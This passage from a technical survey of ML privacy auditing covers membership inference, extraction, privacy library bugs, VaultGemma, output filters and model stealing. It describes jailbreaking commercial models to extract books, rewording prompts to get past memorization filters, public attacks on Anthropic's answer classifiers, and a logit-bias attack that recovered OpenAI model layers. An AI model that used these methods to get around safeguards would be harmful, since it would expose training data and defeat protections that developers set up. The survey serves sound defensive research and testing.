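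The basic version of the audit trains on a separate set of canaries, so it tests the training program and not the model that a company will release. A second version trains the model on its real task and the audit task together, which slightly reduces accuracy. Developers who want to check their own code should generally use the white-box audit, because it can detect smaller errors. An outsider who can't run that audit should treat a low result as weak evidence of privacy.

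### Sampling in the proof and shuffling in the code

Liu and Xiong note that DP-SGD's guarantee depends on random sampling as well as on clipping and noise. The formula for privacy loss assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Many training programs instead shuffle the dataset before each pass and divide it into batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass.

This can make a large difference to the guarantee. In the example with 2,000 steps and batches of 500 from 50,000 records, training makes 20 passes. If an attacker knew which batch contained the record in each pass, the random choice of batches would provide no protection. Each appearance would add 1/σ², or 1, so the total would be 20 instead of 0.34. Shuffling hides some information from a real attacker, so 20 is pessimistic. But a developer who shuffles and then reports the ε for independent sampling claims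 a guarantee that the proof doesn't provide.

Testers can often spot this by checking batch sizes. Independent sampling produces batches of varying sizes, so if every batch has exactly 500 records, the program isn't sampling as the proof assumes. An audit that retrains the model should form batches the same way the real training program does, or it could miss the problem.

### Bugs in privacy libraries

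Developers usually rely on existing differential privacy software, which can also contain errors. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their audit relied on the fact that a private algorithm should touch private data only in certain steps, which add noise, and did not involve attacking finished models.

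Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of each noise-adding step. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, with the same random numbers, and makes each noise-adding step return the recorded output. Everything outside those steps should be identical in the two runs. If it isn't, private data has leaked into a part of the program that adds no noise. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise-adding step and checks that they differ by no more than the bound used to set the amount of noise. The test is quick enough to run after every code change, and it shows which step went wrong.

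The table gives some of the errors.

| Library | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values in a copy of the data, then uses the original | One extreme record can have an unlimited effect |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Uses only a feature's lower limit to set the noise | Too little noise, or none |
| Synthcity | Uses a noise formula that gives zero at certain settings | The program releases exact values |
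| MOSTLY AI | Runs two private calculations on a column but counts one | The real ε can be twice the reported one |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of training records to scale its updates | The size of the dataset leaks |

Only the Opacus error in this table concerns DP-SGD, and it matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. The audit found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two other libraries for private training. Most of the remaining errors were in software for statistics, simpler models or synthetic data.

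Some programs leak information even though their calculations are correct. Diffprivlib's logistic regression takes its list of possible labels from the training data. If a hospital used it to train a classifier of diagnoses, a rare disease would be on the list only if at least one patient in the data had it. Another library, Private-PGM, by contrast, made a calculation error. It underestimated how much one record could affect a result, although the original research code had used the right value. Developers apparently introduced the error when they moved the code into the library, so a program needs an audit after changes as well as before its first use.

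Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first error in each implementation, so there may be more. Where they found no error, the result applies only to the datasets and program paths they tested.

The software that generates the noise can also be faulty. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) describes two such flaws. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the exact digits of a noisy result can reveal something about the original value. The time the computer takes to generate the noise can also reveal how large the noise is. An audit that measures only a model's loss on a canary would probably miss both flaws.

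### What counts as one record

Even a correct guarantee may protect less than people assume. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) covers common pitfalls in applying differential privacy. One is the unit of privacy, which determines what counts as a single record. Under NIST's definition of *event-level privacy*, for example, neighboring datasets differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais point out that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ.

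If a patient has 50 visits in a hospital's data and each visit counts as one record, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per visit only implies ε = 5 for the patient, because the effects of the 50 records can add up. An audit that plants a single visit as a canary would not reveal this weaker protection. To test a guarantee for whole patients, the tester should invent a patient with 50 visits and include either all of them or none.

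Testers also need to know whether neighboring datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. If each record can add at most c to a sum, removing one changes the sum by at most c, but replacing one can change it by up to 2c, so noise that is sufficient for removal may be too weak for replacement. The definition also determines whether the number of records is private. The Opacus error violates a guarantee about adding or removing records, but would be harmless if the size of the dataset were public. Cebere and colleagues found that unclear definitions were a recurring source of errors and recommend that libraries make users choose a definition explicitly.

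Near and Darais compare differentially private software to cryptographic software, which is easy to get wrong, and advise developers to use existing libraries where possible. The advice is still sensible after the 2026 audit, if developers test the libraries too. They also warn that differential privacy does not protect data during collection, storage or analysis. If an attacker steals the hospital's original records, the guarantee for the trained model does not protect the patients. According to NIST's slides on the draft, noise has a bigger impact on small groups, so testers should measure a private model's accuracy for each group as well as overall.

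## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

Many models have no formal privacy guarantee, and others have one with an ε so large that it rules out very little. Testers measure how much such a model reveals by attacking it, mostly with membership inference and training data extraction, and counting their successes. The results can matter legally. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* that the European Data Protection Board cites membership inference in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous.

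### The likelihood ratio attack

The simplest membership inference attack, like the audits with many training runs, guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. But some records are harder than others, so a classifier may have a higher loss on a training photo of a boat on land than on a clear photo of a frog it didn't train on.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by judging each record against its own baseline. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) works as follows:

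1. Train many reference models, also called shadow models, on random samples of similar data. Half of the models train on the record in question and half do not.
2. Get each model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to a score, φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The conversion spreads out values near 0 and 1, so the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from models that did not.
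4. Compute the target model's score on the record and compare how likely it is under each distribution:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the target model is 98% confident about a photo, which gives a score of about 3.9. If reference models average 4 when trained with the photo and 1 when trained without it, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, the target's score is about 65 times as likely if the photo was in its training data. For an easy photo, the averages might be 4 and 3.8. Λ is then about 1, so the same 98% confidence is almost no evidence of whether the model trained on the photo.

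If the fitted distributions are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on this score has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the test may be suboptimal when the scores are not normally distributed.

One set of reference models can serve for every record, because each model trains on a random half of the data. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for CIFAR-10, each taking about six minutes to train. They also describe an offline version of the attack for attackers who can't train new models after choosing a record to test. It uses only models that did not train on the record and checks whether the target model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

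Newer attacks need less computation. RMIA can work with one or two reference models, and Lassila and colleagues report that their attack, BASE, matches or beats both LiRA and RMIA while using much less computation. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art when the attacker has enough reference models.

### Why average accuracy misleads

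Researchers used to report how often an attack guessed correctly on an equal mix of members and non-members of the training data. The simple loss attack looks fairly good by that measure, with 60% accuracy on one of Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of photos with the lowest losses, which it was most confident were members, and right every time on the 1% with the highest losses. The attack could therefore reliably identify only photos that were not in the training data, which is much less of a threat to privacy.

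Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is dangerous.

They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the loss attack's TPR at this FPR was 0.0%. An older attack that made confident guesses only about unusual photos had a lower average accuracy (53.5%) but a higher TPR (2.2%). LiRA did best on both measures, with an average accuracy of 63.8% and a TPR of 8.4%.

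### The most exposed records

Even the TPR at a low FPR can hide a serious leak, because it measures the share of all members that an attack identifies. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately terrible defense called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a test with 25,000 members, exposing this person raises the TPR by only 0.004 percentage points. Adding more people to the test makes the defense look even better, although that person still has no privacy.

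Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on almost 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the photos. Across all photos, the attack identified 4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. They then calculated a TPR and FPR for each photo by comparing the models trained on it with those that were not. For the most exposed photo, the TPR was 99.9% at the same FPR. The most exposed photos were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labeled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

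Few testers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues recommend planting canaries that imitate the most exposed record. They used 500 canaries and 64 models per defense, and put each canary in the training data of half the models. Each model served in turn as the target, with the other 63 as reference models. This gave 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries that were not in the target's training data, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

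The measured true positive rate (TPR) depends heavily on the choice of canaries. The 500 most exposed real photos had a combined TPR of only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. Photos with random wrong labels came close to 99.9%. Canaries should also differ from each other, as in one-run audits, because similar ones interfere.

### Five defenses without guarantees

Aerni and colleagues tested five defenses that have no formal guarantee:

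- **HAMP** trains the model to be less confident. It then replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the labels in the same order.
- **RelaxLoss** keeps the training loss from falling much below a set level.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model to imitate them, using for each photo only the models that did not train on that photo.
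- **Self-supervised learning (SSL)** trains most of the network on photos without labels, then adds a simple classifier. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
- **Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD)** trains one model on the private photos and uses it to label synthetic images, which then serve as training data for a second model.

Standard LiRA relies on the model's confidence in a label, which is a poor signal for two of these defenses, HAMP and SSL. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores, so the researchers attacked it using only the labels it predicted for slightly altered copies of each photo. SSL trains most of the network to produce similar internal representations for altered versions of the same photo, so the researchers used the network's weights to measure how similar those representations were.

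The researchers also adapted the canaries to the defenses. Wrong labels worked well against HAMP, RelaxLoss and DFKD, but SSL makes little use of labels, so the researchers planted unfamiliar photos from ImageNet instead. For SELENA, they planted pairs of identical photos and gave one photo in each pair a wrong label. SELENA never uses a model's prediction for a photo that the model trained on, but it does use predictions for the photo's twin, which can reveal the wrong label. The TPR was 13.8% for mislabeled photos alone and 52.7% for those with twins. Each twin was in the training data only half the time, which kept the TPR from going much above 50%. When the researchers always included the twins, the TPR was 99.7%.

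The table shows TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%, with test accuracy measured on the models that trained with canaries.

| Defense | Test accuracy | TPR, standard LiRA on random photos | TPR, adapted attack on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
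| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD looked like the most private of the five methods in the standard test, but only RelaxLoss did worse on canaries. Some earlier papers had argued that methods like DFKD protect privacy because their synthetic images do not look like the training photos. The canary results show that this visual resemblance has little to do with leakage.

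### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

The developers of these defenses had compared them with DP-SGD models that were at most 80% accurate. Aerni and colleagues used recent techniques for improving DP-SGD's accuracy and added so little noise that ε was 3,558, which is useless as a guarantee. Yet their model was slightly more accurate than HAMP, the best of the other defenses, and leaked only about a tenth as much. It leaked so little because the attackers saw only the finished model instead of every update, and the canaries were less extreme than the worst case that the guarantee covers.

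DP-SGD's advantage disappeared at higher accuracy. At 91.8% accuracy, it leaked more about its training data than SELENA, which was about one percentage point more accurate. Any defense may have trouble limiting leakage at this level, because Vitaly Feldman has proved that when data contain many rare cases, a classifier must memorize some of their labels to reach the best possible accuracy.

All of these results are for CIFAR-10. The researchers also used standard LiRA against DP-SGD because they knew of no adapted attack that did better on a finished model. A future attack could therefore narrow the gap. Even so, developers who propose a new defense without a guarantee should compare it with a DP-SGD model of similar accuracy.

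### Strong membership inference on language models

LiRA takes far more computation for language models because the attacker has to pretrain the reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on up to 50 million passages of web text. In the main tests, they used 128 reference models per attack and trained each model for a single pass over about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

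The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that an attack scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, so it worked, but not very well. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest model.

Repeating training data made the attack more effective. For a model with 44 million parameters, one pass through the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes through half of it gave 0.744. The AUC for a larger model reached 0.797 with ten passes. Longer passages and passages that came late in training also tended to be more vulnerable.

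A low AUC doesn't mean every passage is safe, for the same reason that average accuracy was misleading for images. Hayes and colleagues' results for individual passages also varied considerably with the random seed. The largest model they attacked is far smaller than leading commercial models, for which training 128 reference models would be impractical.

### Tests that compared different kinds of text

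Earlier papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 with attacks that used much less compute and no reference models. Most of these papers had used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members, rather than randomly dividing one collection of text into the two groups. An attack could therefore score well by recognizing old text.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used "blind" attacks, which never query the model, to demonstrate the problem. On eight published test sets, these beat the best reported results of real attacks. In WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. At an FPR of 5%, the best real attack had a TPR of 43.2%. Checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 onward gave 52.3%, and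 a classifier based on word counts reached 94.7%.

Choosing texts with closer dates reduces the problem but may not remove it. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term from a template for a conference with a March deadline. A blind attack still slightly beat the best real attack, with a true positive rate of 2.7% against 2.5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

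Testers can avoid the problem by using models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. They can also run a blind attack first. If it beats guessing, the test set is not fair. *FiMMIA* (2025) did this for several newer test sets and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. It rated the image collection LAION-MI as mostly unaffected, based on an average measure. But Das and colleagues had identified 8.9% of LAION-MI's members at an FPR of 1% from the captions alone, so testers should also measure the blind attack's success at low FPRs.

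### Counting extracted text

The standard extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Some testers also count near matches, such as a continuation that differs by at most 10%.

One attempt per passage can miss text that the model produces only occasionally. If the model produces the right continuation with probability q, an attacker who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability

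1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues used this formula to compare extraction with membership inference. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were members. But for the easiest of those 713 to extract, q was about 0.00001, so an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extracting it. Membership inference can therefore identify a training passage that the model is unlikely to reproduce. Exact matching also misses paraphrased leaks, such as output that discloses a patient's diagnosis to a stranger in different wording from the medical record.

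Attackers can still extract large amounts of training data from deployed models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked for more. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages to exclude short chance matches.

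Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak, but Claude and GPT-4.1 had to be jailbroken first. Jailbreaking GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude, and it refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the percentages should not be used to rank them.

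Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. They also mainly used books that an open model was known to have memorized, and famous books probably appear in training data many times, in whole or in part. The results show that safeguards on deployed models can fail to stop extraction, but they are a poor guide to the risk for a private email that appears once in the training data. As of December 2025, the method still worked on some of the four systems, but all four models have since been superseded.

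### Privacy for the fine-tuning data alone

Developers often start with an ordinary pretrained language model and use differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data. The privacy guarantee then doesn't cover anything the model memorized in pretraining.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, attacked models fine-tuned with differential privacy. For a model with 1 billion parameters and ε = 8, the RMIA attack had an average AUC of 0.78 when the private data resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 when it did not. They conclude that similar data are at greater risk. But the pattern depended on the fine-tuning method and reversed when they trained only the model's last layer, with AUCs of 0.70 for similar data and 0.87 for dissimilar data. A weaker attack that used the original pretrained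 model as its only reference had average AUCs of 0.55 and 0.51, so a tester who relied on it would have found almost no leakage.

Some of the benchmark's other results can't be right. If a guarantee of ε = 0.1 holds, no attack can have an expected AUC above about 0.53, yet Marek and colleagues report AUCs of up to 0.80. Either the training code did not provide the guarantee or the test gave the attacker an unfair advantage, so the results for ε = 8 also call for some caution.

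### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it. This slightly overstates the protection, since ε = 2 still allows one sequence to make an outcome up to 7.4 times as likely.

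The guarantee is weaker for information that appears in several sequences. The same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so the guarantee for a short document with seven copies is only ε = 14. A person whose details appear on hundreds of web pages gets almost no formal protection. Sinha and McKenna write that a guarantee for each user would be better where developers know which data belong to whom.

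Sinha and colleagues also ran the standard extraction test on about 1 million training passages. They found no exact or near matches for VaultGemma, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount. If the passages were a random sample, the true match rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. However, that rate is an average over ordinary text, and they did not use canaries or search for the most exposed passages.

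The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

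Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

Private training also works best with very large batches, because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch and a larger batch reduces its effect. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. The model trained on about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training data.

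### Rare facts and small groups

VaultGemma's biggest relative loss was in factual knowledge, and later research suggests why. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles on topics from the training data and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

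| Model | Correct claims, new AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning with ε = 8 brought no measurable gain on the AI topics, most of which did not exist when GPT-J's pretraining ended. It helped a little with science, where the model probably knew related material already. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. The private models also wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn.

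The differences in the table are modest, and the automatic checker often disagreed with people. But human reviewers of 30 articles found a similar pattern. Among the better articles, the source text supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's (ε = 16). The problem did not show up in perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text. On the science topics, the private model often had better perplexity even though it got more facts wrong.

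Training with differential privacy could harm small groups of people, because the added noise is much more likely to obscure a pattern found in ten patients' records than one found in ten thousand. Overall accuracy may barely change when this happens. If a group makes up 1% of the test data and the model's accuracy for that group falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. Testers who measure each group separately need enough records to detect a difference. With 100 records from a group, the margin of error is up to about 10 points.

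## Restricting what the model returns

Developers can also leave a model as it is and limit what its interface gives out.

| Control | Target | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, rounding or distorting confidence scores | Membership inference, copying | Attack's TPR at a low FPR, with and without true scores |
| Returning only a label | Membership inference, copying, evasion attacks that use scores | Queries and cost per success, with scores and with labels alone |
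| Blocking text that matches training data | Extraction of training data | Exact and near matches let through; ordinary text blocked |
| Screening answers with a classifier | Jailbreaks, leaks of private data | Harmful or private answers let through; harmless answers blocked |
| Limiting queries | Copying and other attacks that need many queries | Accounts, time and money per success; ordinary users blocked |

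Some of these controls remove information, while others only make the attacker send more queries. Testers can find out which by running their best attack with and without the control and plotting its success against the number of queries. If both curves reach the same level, the control has only increased the number of queries needed. If success levels off lower with the control, the control has removed something this attack needs, though a different attack may not need it. Forcing the attacker to send more queries can still be worthwhile, but developers should report how many it takes to reach a fixed level of success.

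### Confidence masking

Many membership inference attacks, including LiRA, rely on confidence scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a group of defenses that hide or distort these scores but barely change the predicted labels. The paper calls this confidence masking, by analogy with gradient masking. MemGuard, for example, alters the scores to mislead membership tests but never changes the top label.

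The labels alone already reveal something. An attacker can simply guess that the model trained on every record it labels correctly and on none of the others. On an equal mix of members and non-members, this "gap attack" is right with probability

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

If a model labels 100% of its training records and 80% of new ones correctly, the gap attack is right 60% of the time.

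An attacker can do better by measuring how much change an input tolerates before its label flips. In a simple linear classifier with two labels, the distance from an input to the boundary between them is

|log(p / (1 − p))| / ‖w‖

where p is the model's confidence and w its weights. If ‖w‖ = 2, a confidence of 98% puts the input about 1.9 from the boundary, and a confidence of 60% puts it 0.2 away. The distance therefore gives the attacker the same information as the hidden score. Neural networks are not linear, but the relationship holds well enough for an attack:

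1. Ask the model to label the record. If the label is wrong, set the distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, move an input with a different label toward the record, as in a label-only evasion attack.
3. Record how close it gets.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, guess that the record was in the training data. The attacker chooses the threshold on a similar model trained for the purpose.

A simpler version adds random noise to many copies of the record and counts how many keep their label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran it on four datasets of personal records, with 10,000 queries per record. The table shows each attack's accuracy at inferring membership, where chance is 50%.

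| Dataset | Gap attack | Scores, no defense | Scores, MemGuard | Labels only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital stays) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to guessing and had no effect on the label-only one. Its developers had tuned their test attacks on models without MemGuard, so the tests were static. The 50.0% result should have been a warning, because anyone who receives scores can also read off the label and run the gap attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest using the gap attack as a baseline, because if a score-based attack does much worse than it, the defense is probably masking confidence. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine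 Learning* (2021) reports that later attacks beat MemGuard even when they used its distorted scores.

Returning only labels makes attacks more expensive. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match an attack that uses the model's scores. At the prices of the time, that was about $0.25 per image, or $250 for 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by 4 percentage points.

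These models were small and badly overfit, and the results are average accuracies, which can hide how well an attack performs at low false positive rates. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a label-only attack that needs just one query, notes that earlier label-only attacks struggled to reach high true positive rates under that condition. They may still work on the most exposed records, because Aerni and colleagues' label-only attack on HAMP did well on canaries. Among the defenses that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested, only differentially private training and very strong regularization, which penalizes large weights, consistently reduced membership inference, and both made the models less accurate.

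### Filters on memorized text

A language model's developer can block outputs that copy the training data. In 2022, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach using a stricter filter called MemFree. Before the model outputs a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a ten-token sequence found in the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

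MemFree stores runs of training text in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags one that was not stored. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes for 800 gigabytes of training text because it held only runs that occurred at least ten times. It would therefore not have covered a private email that appeared once.

Even when the filter works as designed, the model still leaks memorized text. If a model has memorized a 50-token passage, changing every tenth token is enough to avoid a match while leaving the other 45 intact. Models made such small changes without any prompting from an attacker, by misspelling a word, changing the spacing or replacing "and" with "&". Many of the close copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers, which is a privacy risk if they include someone's account numbers.

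An attacker can also ask for a different style, and no developer could list every style in advance. Copilot refused to complete a famous video game function, but reproduced it when the prompt used French variable names or formatted the code as comments. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM often continued well-known texts when the prompt was entirely in lowercase or had double spaces.

Testers who count only exact matches will therefore report zero leakage for a filter like MemFree. Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of words two texts share. They counted a passage as memorized if the model's continuation scored above 0.75 against the real one. On models without a filter, this method found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and warn that it can count too much or too little. For instance,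 it would miss a translation, which would score near zero. Testers should report exact and near matches separately, read a sample of both, and search for sensitive facts, such as a phone number, in any wording. They should also run the filter on ordinary text, because a shorter matching length catches more copies but blocks more common phrases.

### Classifiers that screen answers

A classifier can flag an answer based on its meaning, so a misspelling is less likely to get past it. It also checks the model's output directly, whereas an input filter has to predict that output from the request. An attacker can respond by asking for the answer in code or in harmless-looking pieces, so testers need to attack the model and classifier together.

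Testers should first measure how often attacks succeed without the classifier. If the model already refuses 90% of harmful requests, a classifier that does nothing would appear to have a block rate of 90%. Anthropic published such a comparison in early 2025 for a system that screens both prompts and answers. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That increase could be chance, but at the same rate a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

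The 10,000 prompts were a fixed set, but when Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. The figures don't separate the effects of the two classifiers, so they don't show how well screening answers would work alone. Testers can find out by recording which classifier blocked each attempt and repeating the test with one switched off.

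Many services display an answer while the model is still writing it. A classifier that checks only the finished answer may block it after the user has already read it, so testers should count everything that reached the user before the block.

### Accuracy and fidelity in copied models

Someone who copies a model may want the copy to do well on the same task, which researchers call accuracy, or to give the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, which they call fidelity. Two spam filters can both be 90% accurate and disagree on 20% of messages if they make their mistakes on different ones. Accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants a good spam filter, but a spammer who wants to practice on the copy needs fidelity, because a message that fools the copy has to fool the original too.

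Testers measure a copied model's accuracy on the task's test set, and its fidelity by how often it agrees with the original on the same inputs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap, close copies of commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which search engines use to match pages to queries. Someone could use such a copy to write pages that rank higher than they should in the original system.

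### Recovering a production model's final layer

An attacker can sometimes recover a model's actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of OpenAI models through the public interface, with the company's permission.

A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p). The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary:

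z = W · g(p)

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. With three tokens and a width of two, for example, all possible score lists would lie on a single plane. An attacker who collects scores for more than h random prompts finds that each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and can learn the width by counting the independent lists. A standard matrix decomposition then recovers the final layer up to a change of coordinates, as W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

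OpenAI's interface did not return all the scores. It gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias B to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens at a time and push them into the top five alongside the usual favorite, R. If y is a returned log-probability, then for each boosted token i

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every score relative to R. With 100,000 tokens, that takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

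Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of ada (width 1,024) for $4 and of babbage (width 2,048) for $12. OpenAI confirmed the widths. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and the researchers estimated that recovering the full layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. They saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers, and the final layer alone has little practical use.

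The researchers also measured how many queries the attack would need against more restricted interfaces.

| Interface | Queries per score | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, any bias | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| No log-probabilities, any bias | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

If the log-probabilities are hidden, the attacker needs about 15 times as many queries but can still recover the scores. The attacker adjusts the biases until the model returns a different token, then uses those biases to work out how far apart the two tokens' scores were. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden words would stop this attack, but it would also remove a feature that developers use to control the form of answers. After the researchers told them about the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more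 expensive.

### Hidden reasoning

Most attackers who copy language models use distillation, which means training a student model on another model's outputs. Student models learn more from step-by-step reasoning than from answers alone, so many companies hide the reasoning and return only the answer and a short summary.

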